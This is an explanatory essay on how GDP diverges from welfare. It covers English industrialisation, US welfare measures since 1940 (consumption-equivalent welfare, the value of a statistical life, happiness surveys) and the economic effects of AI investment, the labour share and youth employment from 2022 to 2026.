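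Bodenhorn and his co-authors tested this idea on 169 sets of height data from 40 countries. Heights fell by at least 1 cm within a decade in more than half of the samples of volunteers, but in only 20% of the samples from countries that called up and measured nearly all young men. The difference remained after they allowed for region, period and sample size.

Grown men born in the same year should have the same average height whether they enlist at 24 or at 28. If the averages differ, the army must have been attracting different kinds of men at different times. Both British samples failed this test.

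That result makes the British height series poor evidence that health declined, but it doesn't rule out a decline. The population could have become shorter while recruitment also changed, and Britain has no records of universal conscription from this period to separate the two effects. The deaths of young children are therefore much better evidence of harm than the heights of soldiers.

### Winners and losers

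Machinery first raised handloom weavers' wages and then made them collapse. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how the spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn cheap and cloth more affordable. Demand for weavers grew, and their wages rose. Then power looms took over weaving too. Engels found weavers in Manchester working up to 18 hours a day for collapsing pay, with little other work available.

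An average can easily hide a disaster like this. If weavers are 5% of all workers and start on the average wage, halving their pay lowers the average by only 2.5%, and a small rise in everyone else's pay would offset that.

Children worked long hours in the mills beside dangerous machines. Their wages added to household income, which could therefore rise because a child was doing harmful work. Infants and toddlers in the poorest towns faced worse risks. In Liverpool, about 30% of children who reached the age of one in 1838–44 died before they were five. The figure rose to 35% in the late 1840s, when refugees from the Irish famine arrived desperately ill and cholera broke out. However, the arrivals also distorted the town's statistics.

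Owners of factories and other businesses gained most clearly. Landowners' rents rose slowly, but their share of national income shrank. Some workers also gained, including those who took new jobs building and maintaining machines.

### Adding up the gains and losses

*Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) describes how Gallardo Albarrán and Herman de Jong tried to combine income, life expectancy, working time and inequality into one measure of English welfare. Between 1760 and 1800, life expectancy rose by five years, enough to offset falling real wages. But inequality also rose, and the working year grew from roughly 2,500 hours to 3,200 over the period they studied, with the increase over by about 1800. By their measure, welfare fell by about 0.3% a year until 1800 and then rose by about 0.7% a year until 1850.

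At those rates, welfare was 11% lower in 1800 than in 1760 and didn't return to its 1760 level until about 1817. By 1850 it was about 26% higher than in 1760. GDP per person rose slightly between 1760 and 1800, while welfare fell. Over the whole period from 1760 to 1850, both rose, but GDP per person rose more.

Gallardo Albarrán puts the worst years before 1800 and Allen puts them afterwards, mainly because they disagree about wages. Gallardo Albarrán estimates that real wages fell by almost 0.3% a year before 1800, while Allen estimates that they rose by 0.39%. With Allen's wages, the combined measure would probably have risen in those years. The finding that welfare fell is therefore uncertain, though the longer working hours were a real loss whichever wage series is used.

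The measure also leaves out pollution, schooling and the strict discipline of factory work. Gallardo Albarrán suspects that including them would not change his main conclusion that workers' lives improved greatly only after 1850.

### What people could have known at the time

People in 1800 had no figures for GDP per person and no index of real wages, because economists constructed both much later. A weaver knew that his pay had collapsed, and anyone could see the price of bread, but they couldn't tell from this how the average worker was doing.

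Deaths were the first part of welfare that the government measured well. Civil registration began in 1837, and the Registrar-General, the official in charge, published a table of life expectancy for Liverpool in 1843 and one for Manchester in 1846. In an 1842 report to the government on sanitary conditions, the reformer Edwin Chadwick put the average age at death in labourers' families at 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. These figures exaggerated the difference, because a town with a fast-growing population has more young people, which lowers its average age at death. But the towns were much deadlier, and the inquiries made this hard to deny.

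The death records could show where people were dying but not whether mortality had worsened, because there were no reliable earlier figures for large towns. They began only in 1837, when the long standstill in wages was nearly over and life expectancy had already stopped rising.

Registering deaths earlier would have solved only part of the problem. If officials had counted deaths from 1760, they would have seen lives getting longer for 60 years and might have concluded that nothing was wrong, even though people were working hundreds of extra hours a year. A survey of working time would have shown the longer hours before 1800. Death rates by age and place would have been more useful after 1820, when deaths of young children rose.

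### How the stagnation ended

Wages recovered first, which Allen attributes to investment catching up with technology by the middle of the century. Kishtainy adds that later inventions created new kinds of work as well as replacing old ones, so employers needed more people. Cheap American grain and emigration also raised real wages, but Allen thinks they were secondary because his model produces most of the increase without them.

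New laws protected some of the workers who had fared worst in the labour market. From 1833 most textile mills could no longer employ children under nine, and inspectors enforced limits on older children's hours. In 1847 Parliament set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills. These laws did little for handloom weavers, whose trade was disappearing.

Life expectancy began its lasting rise only in the 1870s, some 30 years after wages had started to grow. Families could spend higher wages on more food, but sewers had to be built for whole towns. Szreter blamed the earlier neglect of sewers partly on local taxpayers who didn't want to pay for them. In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to many working men in towns, and a law of 1875 made local authorities responsible for sewers and water supply. Szreter and Mooney attribute most of the rise in life expectancy to public health work from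 the late 1860s onwards.

Scarlet fever also became much less deadly. In Davenport's figures for 15 large towns, deaths between the ages of one and five fell from an average of 192 per 1,000 in the 1860s to 164 in the 1870s and 140 in the 1880s. If scarlet fever caused the same share of these deaths as it did nationally, its decline accounts for roughly 25% of the first fall and 70% of the second. Something else must have caused most of the first fall, and the timing fits public health work well. Better food could also have helped, since wages were rising at the same time.

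### Differences from early farming

In England, output per person kept rising even as the population grew faster than before, but typical workers fell behind. Allen argues that this happened because profits took a larger share of income, while Crafts argues that the goods workers made became cheap relative to the goods they bought. GDP per person did not reveal this problem, though it would have shown the lack of progress among early farmers, whose population growth used up much or all of the gain in food.

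The English stagnation was also far shorter: real wages stagnated for about 30 years and life expectancy for about 50, whereas people in parts of Europe took thousands of years to regain the height of earlier foragers. English capitalists reinvested part of their profits, technology kept improving, and voters could eventually make their councils build sewers. But a child born in Liverpool around 1840 had a life expectancy of 27 years, which was shorter than the period of stagnant wages.

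## The United States since 1940 under different welfare measures

American records since 1940 cover output, spending, working hours and deaths, and pollsters have asked Americans for decades how happy they are. English officials in 1800 had almost none of this information. Yet economists using the American records still disagree about how much life has improved, and some of their calculations show no improvement since 1980. Wolfers (2026), in *GDP Doesn't Count Love*, argues that whether GDP is a good measure depends on what someone wants to know. Whether an alternative measure is good also depends on the question being asked.

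### A life measured in consumption

In 2005, GDP per person in France was 67% of the American figure, but French people lived almost three years longer, worked far fewer hours and had less unequal living standards. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combine these differences into one measure. They imagine someone who must live a whole life in one of the two countries without knowing who they will be there, so they could be rich or poor, and could die young. If this person would be equally happy with a French life or an American life with 8% less consumption every year, then French welfare is 92% of American welfare. Economists call this measure consumption-equivalent welfare.

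In its simplest form, the comparison adds up four differences:

log (French welfare ÷ US welfare) = value of a year of life × (extra years of life ÷ US life expectancy) + log (French consumption ÷ US consumption) + value of extra leisure − ½ × difference in the variance of log consumption

The last term accounts for inequality. An extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so someone who doesn't know which they will be would rather have the average for certain.

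Life expectancy was 80.1 years in France and 77.4 in the United States, a difference of 3.5%. With a year of life worth about four and a half years of consumption, this difference raises French welfare by about 17%. The full calculation uses household surveys and also accounts for inequality in working hours. This table applies the adjustments one after another.

| Adjustment | French level as % of US level |
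|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67 |
| French people consume a smaller share of income | 58 |
| They live longer | 67 |
| They work less (535 hours a year per person, compared with 877) | 73 |
| Their consumption is less unequal | 81 |
| Their working hours are less unequal | 92 |

The final figure depends on several judgements. Jones and Klenow assume that everyone has the same preferences, value the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $6 million, and leave out illness, the environment, public safety and political freedom. They also count all time outside paid work as leisure, including housework and the days of an unemployed person who wants a job. The French advantage in leisure may therefore be smaller than it appears, but leaving leisure out of the calculation would still put French welfare at about 84% of the American level.

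Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, GDP per person has a correlation of 0.98 with consumption-equivalent welfare. The correlation is this high mostly because the richest country has more than 60 times the income of the poorest. The two measures still typically differ by about 35%.

The same method can compare one country at two dates. Between 1984 and 2006, American income per person grew by 2.1% a year and welfare by 3.1%. Longer lives added 0.9 percentage points to annual welfare growth, and a rise in the share of income that Americans consumed added 0.5. Longer working hours and greater inequality subtracted 0.4. The gain from consuming a larger share of income is questionable, because it leaves less to invest and may reduce consumption later.

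The loss of leisure is questionable too. Paid work rose from 810 to 889 hours per person, but some of it replaced housework, which Jones and Klenow count as leisure. Stevenson reports that American mothers did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965, more than mothers and fathers together do now. She also cites time-use studies that found leisure rose markedly between the mid-1960s and the early 2000s.

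Brouillette, Jones and Klenow (2025), in *Race and Economic Well-Being in the United States*, extended the calculation to 2022, added the effect of imprisonment and stopped counting unemployment as leisure. Welfare grew by 2.2% a year for white Americans and 3.3% for Black Americans, faster than earnings in both cases. Black Americans' welfare rose from 40% of white Americans' to 59%. The remaining 41% gap is much larger than the 16% gap in consumption, mainly because Black Americans still die about four years younger.

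In an earlier version of the paper, Brouillette, Jones and Klenow (2021) used more limited data to go back to 1940. They estimate that Black Americans' welfare rose 26-fold by 2019, while consumption per person in the country as a whole rose fivefold. On these measures, growth hid part of an enormous gain for people who had started far behind, rather than a fall in welfare.

### Food and string quartets

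Consumption-equivalent welfare starts from price-adjusted consumption figures, so any faults in those adjustments affect it too. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks one of these faults cannot be fixed. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by spending on each, and a new good can lower this average while making everyone better off.

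Suppose an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. The number of performances grows by only 1% a year, because four musicians can't play much faster than they used to. As people get enough to eat, they spend more of their money on music. When they spend half of it on music, real growth is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%

When people spend 90% on music, growth is 1.4%, and it keeps falling towards 1%. If nobody had invented the quartet, growth would have stayed at 5% forever. Real GDP would eventually have been far higher, though people would have had the same food and no music.

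The example assumes that food can give a person only so much satisfaction, however much they have, which seems realistic. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* repeats a case from Trammell's work with the Stanford economist Charles Jones, the co-author of the consumption measure above. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today, but he couldn't have bought them at any price.

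Trammell accepts that life is nearly always better in richer countries than in poorer ones, and in a country's richer decades than in its poorer ones. But he argues that GDP can't rank the different paths technology might take. People could live better on a path that brings many new goods than on one that brings more and more of the same goods, even if measured growth is slower.

The quartet example shows only that a large error is possible. Old Sears catalogues provide some evidence of an actual one. Two MIT economists used them to track the quality of American goods. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports their estimate that consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with about tenfold in existing statistics. They concluded that much of the apparent inflation was improvement in the goods. For example, $5.98 bought a plain gingham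 dress in 1922 and an ornate silk one in 1928.

### Inferring welfare from the price of risk

Trammell and Jones avoid price indexes by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people will trade for a small change in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million.

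A worker who takes this job gives up a 1 in 10,000 chance of everything that the rest of life is worth to her, which economists call her lifetime utility. In return she gets $1,000, and the value of each of those dollars to her is the marginal utility of spending. If the pay is only just enough to persuade her, the gain equals the loss:

1,000 × marginal utility = lifetime utility ÷ 10,000

Rearranging this gives

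VSL = lifetime utility ÷ marginal utility of spending

The division matters because a high VSL can mean either that life is very good or that an extra dollar adds little to the welfare of someone who already has plenty. Measuring the change in lifetime utility therefore also requires knowing how the utility of an extra dollar has changed.

Nobody can observe that directly, but interest rates give a clue. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or save it and spend $104.70 next year, and she is content with how much she is saving. The two options must then be worth the same to her. If she also discounts next year's satisfaction by 1% simply because it comes later, a dollar next year must be worth about 3.7% less to her than a dollar now. In general,

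growth of marginal utility = rate of time preference − interest rate

and so

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + rate of time preference − interest rate

The calculation can use current dollars because inflation raises the growth rate of the VSL and the interest rate by about the same amount, so it cancels out. The method also covers anything that makes life more worth living, even if it has no price, such as cleaner air or political freedom.

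These results come from March 2026 slides that Trammell and Jones labelled preliminary. All figures are percentages per year, and some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Period | Growth of VSL | Time preference | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
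| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years multiplies lifetime utility by about seven. When Trammell and Jones instead assume that the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew in proportion to income, they get a fivefold rise. The conventional method gives only about a doubling, because it assumes that the satisfaction from extra consumption always diminishes at the same rate. For example, if utility is logarithmic and a year at today's average consumption is worth 5 units, doubling consumption raises this to 5.7, a gain of 14%.

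This is also why growth rates from the two methods aren't comparable in size. Jones and Klenow's 3.1% a year is the consumption growth that would raise welfare by the same amount, while the 2.3% is growth in utility itself. The two rates should still have the same sign, but after 1980 they don't. Brouillette and his co-authors find strong gains between 1984 and 2022, while the table shows lifetime utility falling by about 20% between 1980 and 2024.

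### How much depends on the inputs

The fall since 1980 is probably not real. For 1940 to 1980, Trammell and Jones use estimates by the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who applied one method to census data on young men. For 2024, they use the US Department of Transportation's official figure of $13.7 million, which covers people of all ages. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an essay on his earlier version of the calculation, Trammell worried that not much could be learned from joining these sources, because different methods produce such different values.

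Because of the join, the VSL appears to have grown by only 0.4% a year after inflation between 1980 and 2024, even though Americans became much richer. If the VSL instead grew in proportion to income, lifetime utility rose from 4.2 times its 1940 level in 1980 to 5.1 times in 2024, with a dip in between. Whether lifetime utility has risen or fallen since 1980 therefore depends on which VSL series is used.

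The estimates for the earlier decades are also not very reliable. Growth of 10.1% a year in the 1940s and 1.1% in the 1950s would mean that life became 2.7 times as good in one decade and barely improved in the next. Such jumps look more like noise in the VSL estimates than changes in how well people lived. Young men in 1940 may also have expected to die in a war, which would have made their remaining lives seem less valuable. Trammell checked this by starting in 1950 and found that utility still more than tripled by 1980.

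The estimated rise in lifetime utility since 1940 also depends heavily on how much the value of a statistical life (VSL) increases with income. If a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by 0.7%, lifetime utility has risen by only about 30% over those 84 years. If it raises the VSL by 1.3%, lifetime utility has risen 21-fold. Estimates from other research range from 0.7% to 1.5%, which is consistent with both results.

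The result depends just as much on the interest rate. Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, pay slightly less than other safe investments because investors like being able to sell them quickly. Trammell and Jones therefore add one percentage point to the Treasury bill rate. Adding two points instead would reduce the fivefold rise in welfare to roughly a doubling. With three points, Americans would be no better off than in 1940, and with four, their welfare would have fallen by more than half.

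It isn't obvious which rate is right. Someone with money in Treasury bills earns a low rate, but a family paying off a loan at 8% gives up 8% whenever it spends a dollar instead of repaying debt. The allowance for risk is also unfinished. According to the slides, some ways of including it can make utility growth negative.

The result that Americans are less than half as well off as in 1940 is implausible, because they now live longer and have antibiotics, air conditioning and far better legal protection for Black citizens. It reflects the interest rate more than changes in American life. The sevenfold figure is also uncertain, since it comes from the same formula. The best argument that welfare has more than doubled is that no amount of 1940 goods could replace some of the things people have now.

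### A greater fear of death

Even with perfect data, the method would measure how much better people think it is to live than to die. Suppose a man in 1940 and his grandson today both rate their lives at 10, but the man rates death at 5 because he expects to go to heaven, while his grandson rates it at 0 because he expects nothing. The grandson will pay much more to stay alive, and the method would give him twice the "lifetime utility", though his life is no better. Trammell and Jones mention lost belief in an afterlife as a possible reason for the rise in the VSL, along with a stronger wish to stay alive for other people's sake.

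People's beliefs about risk may also have changed. If miners used to underestimate the risks of coal mining, they would have accepted low pay for it, which would have made their VSL look low. Once they learned the true risks, they would have asked for more pay, even if they valued their lives no more than before. Trammell treats the rapid rise as a little evidence for each of these explanations, as well as for real improvement and for errors in the data.

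Some evidence outside the labour market also suggests greater caution. The forum post *The rising premium of life part 2* points out that American parents now give their children much less freedom to roam, which saves no money and often takes extra time. It also estimates that health spending per person has grown about 13.5-fold since 1950 after inflation, while income has grown about fourfold. But the post gives a 35% chance to a broader explanation, that people have become less willing to take risks of any kind, including with their money and careers.

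The spending figures are weaker evidence than the change in parenting. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2013) shows that with ordinary preferences, the value of life can rise faster than consumption as people get richer. A third car adds little enjoyment to a year, but an extra year lets someone enjoy everything they already own. Richer people could therefore spend a growing share of their income on health without becoming more afraid of death.

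The VSL can also move in the opposite direction from happiness. Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, describes how the VSL peaks in the middle of life and then falls, much as people's spending does. Happiness tends to be lowest in middle age. A 45-year-old with a good salary and a stressful life may pay a lot to reduce her risk of dying and still say in a survey that she isn't very happy. On the hedonist view, her survey answer is a better measure of her welfare than the amount she would pay.

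### Does more income make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that in American surveys, richer people were happier than poorer people at any given time, but the country had become much richer since the 1940s without becoming happier. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. He suggested that people judge their income against what others have. If so, a pay rise makes someone happier only if others don't get the same rise.

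Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008. They found that a given percentage difference in income goes with a similar difference in well-being between people within a country, between rich and poor countries, and within countries over time. If only a person's rank among their compatriots mattered, people in rich countries would be no happier on average than people in poor countries, but they are much happier. Stevenson and Wolfers also found no income level beyond which well-being stops rising with income.

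This is strong evidence against the idea that only relative income matters, but weaker evidence that growth by itself makes people happier, because people in richer countries usually also have better health care, cleaner water and more freedom. These are hard to separate from income, but growth helps to pay for some of them, so they are not all rival explanations.

According to Stevenson, the share of people in the United States who call themselves "very happy" has fallen since the early 1990s, and the share who say "not too happy" has grown. A newer survey asks people to rate their lives from 0, the worst life they can imagine for themselves, to 10, the best. *Don't Produce, Be Happy* (Lane, 2026) lists three-year averages for the United States that fell from 7.12 in 2014 to 6.95 in 2020. This small drop came mostly in years of economic growth.

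Stevenson thinks part of the reason may be that the rich received a disproportionate share of the growth. This could explain why happiness rose slowly, but it can't explain a fall on its own. If well-being depends on the logarithm of income, nobody becomes less happy just because someone else's income rises faster. Average happiness would fall only if many people's incomes fell, or if something other than income got worse. (Easterlin's explanation does better here, because on his account people lose when others get ahead of them.)

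The averages also combine groups that did very differently. The happiness gap between Black and white Americans shrank by about two-thirds, which Stevenson attributes to a decline in racism. The gap between people with more and less education widened along with the gap in their incomes. Women's happiness declined from the 1970s, even though they gained many more choices about work and family.

If survey happiness is the right measure of welfare, growth and welfare in the United States have diverged mildly since the early 1990s. By Jones and Klenow's measure, they haven't diverged. Part of the disagreement could come from how people answer surveys. Someone who rates her life at 7 in 2020 may be judging it by a higher standard than her mother used in 1990. But both sets of data could also be right, because people can live longer and consume more while enjoying their lives less.

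### Friends, loneliness and a sense of purpose

Companionship is the most obvious candidate for "something other than income". Americans' time with friends fell between 2003 and 2020, alongside declines in church attendance, club membership and trade union membership. Stevenson cites more recent official figures suggesting that one in three Americans is lonely and one in four has no social or emotional support.

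Those last figures describe a single point in time, so they show that the problem is large but not that it has grown. Spending less time with friends could be a result of unhappiness as well as a cause, since unhappy people may withdraw. And some people who spend more evenings alone may prefer it, especially now that there is so much to watch. Even so, none of the economic measures above would directly record the loss of a friendship. Jones and Klenow's measure, for example, would treat an evening with friends and an evening alone as the same amount of leisure.

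A sense of purpose raises a similar problem, because people in richer countries are no more likely to say that their lives have meaning. Stevenson finds that a country's average income also has little to do with whether its people felt proud of something they did, did something interesting or felt bored the previous day.

Comparisons within one country show a slightly more positive link between income and welfare. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes gave somewhat higher ratings, but income was much more weakly linked to *ikigai* than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life mattered much more.

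A likely reason is that people get meaning from being needed, for example as a parent or a trusted neighbour, and money can't easily buy that. Earning a higher income may even reduce meaning if it leaves less time for such roles. Paid work can also give people a sense of purpose, but not everyone gets this from their job. Stevenson cites research in which low-paid workers felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired.

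Housework in the mid-20th century shows how a gain in productivity can leave people with less sense of purpose. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much hard labour, but at first many women used them to meet higher standards of cleanliness instead of working less. In 1963 Betty Friedan described the dissatisfaction of housewives whose constant activity no longer seemed to have much point. She wanted women to keep the machines and take on other roles, including paid work. The share of women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century.

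GDP leaves out housework, so it overstated the gain from women's new jobs and missed that many women had felt less useful in the years before, even as their household equipment improved. Surveys of purpose might have detected this, although the later fall in women's reported happiness suggests that new roles don't automatically solve the problem.

### Longer lives and early deaths

For most of the period since 1940, health was the clearest success. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that longer lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth between 1970 and 2000, and that half of this came from progress against heart disease. GDP included the cost of the treatments but not the value of the extra years.

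Brouillette and his co-authors find that life expectancy levelled off or fell for both Black and white Americans in the decade before 2022. The pandemic explains the sharp drop in 2020 and 2021, but not the earlier stagnation. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton attribute much of that stagnation to "deaths of despair" from suicide, opioid overdoses and alcohol-related illness. They found the decline in life expectancy especially among white men with less education. Drug overdose deaths rose by about 500% between 1999 and 2021, according to *The rising premium of life part 2*.

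Despair over the economy may not explain these deaths, although they are called "deaths of despair". Stronger drugs can kill more people even if despair has not increased, and access to guns affects how many suicide attempts are fatal. The causes probably also differ between overdoses, suicide and drinking. Whatever the causes, the people who died lost decades of life while national output kept growing.

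Life expectancy also leaves out illness. If people live two years longer but are ill for both, life expectancy rises by two years, while healthy life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, doesn't rise. When Brouillette and his co-authors made a rough allowance for illness, their estimate of the welfare gap between Black and white Americans in 2018 grew by more than 20 percentage points.

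Health spending is an even worse guide to welfare. Lane notes that the United States spends more per person on health care than any other country, but has a slightly lower life expectancy than Saudi Arabia, which spends a fraction as much. All this spending counts towards GDP, and most of it also counts as consumption in Jones and Klenow's measure. If a hospital charges more for treatment that does no more good, measured consumption can rise unless statisticians count the increase as inflation.

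Deaths of despair are another reason not to treat a rising value of a statistical life (VSL) as proof that life has improved for everyone. VSL estimates come mostly from the wages of people who have jobs and care about staying safe in them. The average American worker may be willing to pay more than ever to avoid a fatal accident, but this is little evidence about the welfare of people who have left the labour force and use opioids alone at home.

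## The AI economy from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, American output is growing fast, partly because companies are spending so much on AI. Workers' share of income is at a record low, and employment has fallen among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the typical American's welfare has not clearly fallen, and most of the worrying trends began before AI could have caused them.

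The table compares output with measures of how people are doing. GDP growth comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and investment from *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Productivity and the labour share come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The figures on pay, household income and young workers come from *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026), which collected them from official statistics and central bank research. The last three rows come from the National Center for Health Statistics, the *World Happiness Report 2025* and a 2024 Gallup survey.

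| US measure | Period | Figure | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | Third quarter of 2026 | Up at a 4.3% annual rate | Partly due to AI investment |
| Business investment | Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | Up at a 12.7% annual rate | Partly due to AI spending |
| Output per hour | Year to third quarter of 2026 | Up 2.1% | Unclear |
| Labour share | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8%, the lowest since 1947 | Most of the fall came earlier |
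| Real hourly pay, non-managers | January 2019 to March 2026 | Up 2.4% in total | None shown |
| Real median household income | 2010 to 2024 | Up 1.7% a year | None shown |
| Employment at ages 22–25 in the most exposed occupations | November 2022 to December 2025 | Down 13% | Plausible |
| Life expectancy | 2022 to 2024 | Up from 77.5 to 79.0 years | None shown |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | Average of 2022 to 2024 | 6.72 | Decline began earlier |
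| Adults lonely for much of the previous day | 2024 | 20% | None shown |

The rise in life expectancy is mostly a recovery from the pandemic, helped by a large drop in overdose deaths. Life satisfaction has kept falling since 2020, when the three-year average was 6.95, but it was already falling in the 2010s. Loneliness was lower in 2024 than at its pandemic peak. None of these three series goes past 2024, so they can't show how the much more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have affected people's lives.

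### Data centres, benchmarks and useful results

U.S. output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the quarter before. This is equivalent to growth of about 1.1% in three months. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision from the first estimate of 3.4% to AI building, software investment and consumer spending.

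AI investment adds less to GDP than companies spend on it. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, of which $60 million pays for imported chips and $40 million for local construction. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the AI spending went on imports, which made its net contribution to growth "more modest".

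GDP includes spending on a data centre as it is built, whether or not anyone later benefits from it. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate in the third quarter, while investment in housing shrank at a 3.3% rate. Rainey attributes the fall in housing investment to data centres crowding out home building. Consumer spending also grew in the third quarter, so households shared in the growth, but Brown reports that inflation-adjusted spending stalled in October. Prices that month were 3.8% higher than a year earlier.

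Capability has grown much faster than output. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of it, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

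In programming, much of a gain in AI capability can be lost before it reaches users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

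A likely reason is that writing code is only one step in producing software. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it, fix it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding speeds up those steps less. Some of the extra code may have improved existing programs without leading to a new release. But if few people use the new software, the public probably benefits little from it.

GDP is also a poor measure of whether the extra code is useful. When a company writes software for its own use, statisticians usually value it at what it cost to make, which is mostly programmers' pay. An unused program therefore adds as much to GDP as a useful one that cost the same.

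### Pay and the labour share

The labour share has fallen from 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8% now. It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), so at least seven of the eleven percentage points were lost long before ChatGPT. The latest figure is only a little over one point below the bottom of that range.

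Mixing different measures of the labour share can make AI look much worse. The 59.1% that Kandasamy cites for 2022 and the latest figure of 52.8% come from different series. Comparing them would suggest a fall of more than six points in under four years, but Phillips's series shows no fall close to that size.

Part of the recent fall in the labour share could also come from equipment wearing out. The official labour share divides pay by gross output, which includes what companies must spend to replace old equipment. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a company that depends on them must set aside more of its income to replace them. This lowers the labour share even if the owners are no richer. But owners have gained a lot, as corporate profits, measured after an allowance for worn-out equipment, rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $206 billion in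 the third.

Workers also seem to have received little of the productivity growth in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, while unit labour costs, which are what employers pay workers for each unit of output, fell at a rate of 0.7%. Together these figures imply that hourly pay rose at about 2.9%:

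1.036 × 0.993 ≈ 1.029

Consumer prices rose at a 2.1% rate in the same quarter, so real hourly pay rose at only about 0.8%. Businesses' selling prices were probably rising while their labour costs per unit of output fell, so the labour share probably dropped again. A single quarter is weak evidence, though, and these productivity figures came out before the government raised its estimate of output.

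*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) describes real pay as flat or slightly down. In the article, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the recent productivity gains largely predate AI. If AI has not yet raised output per worker by much, it is unlikely to have caused most of the gap between output and pay.

Median household income grew by 1.7% a year between 2010 and 2024, compared with 2.3% for the richest fifth. The typical household fell behind richer ones, but its income still rose, so economic growth in this period did not hide a fall in typical incomes.

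### Jobs gained and lost

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) also describes stalled hiring. When companies stop hiring but lay off few people, workers with jobs may notice little, while graduates can't find a first job. The unemployment rate includes graduates who are looking for work, but not those who stay at university, stop looking, or settle for a job in a café.

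Companies increasingly cite AI as a reason for layoffs. Kandasamy reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 4,247 job cuts attributed to AI in 2023, 12,742 in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025. It counted another 27,645 in the first three months of 2026, or 12.7% of all announced cuts. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such cuts between May 2023 and October 2026. If both counts use the same kind of company announcements, more than half of these cuts came after March 2026.

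That is a rapid increase, but the number is still small compared with the more than one million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The counts also depend on the reasons companies choose to give. A manager who hired too many people in 2021 may blame AI because investors would rather hear that than an admission of a mistake. Another may not mention AI, to avoid bad publicity. Layoff counts also exclude people whom companies would have hired without AI.

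Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs are a total over more than three years, while the construction figure counts jobs at one time. Many of the people laid off will have found other work since. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished. Goldman sees AI putting downward pressure on employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, and few graphic designers can quickly become electricians.

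The best evidence of harm concerns young people. Kandasamy cites research by Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who found a 13% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly because new entrants were less likely to find jobs, not because companies dismissed young workers.

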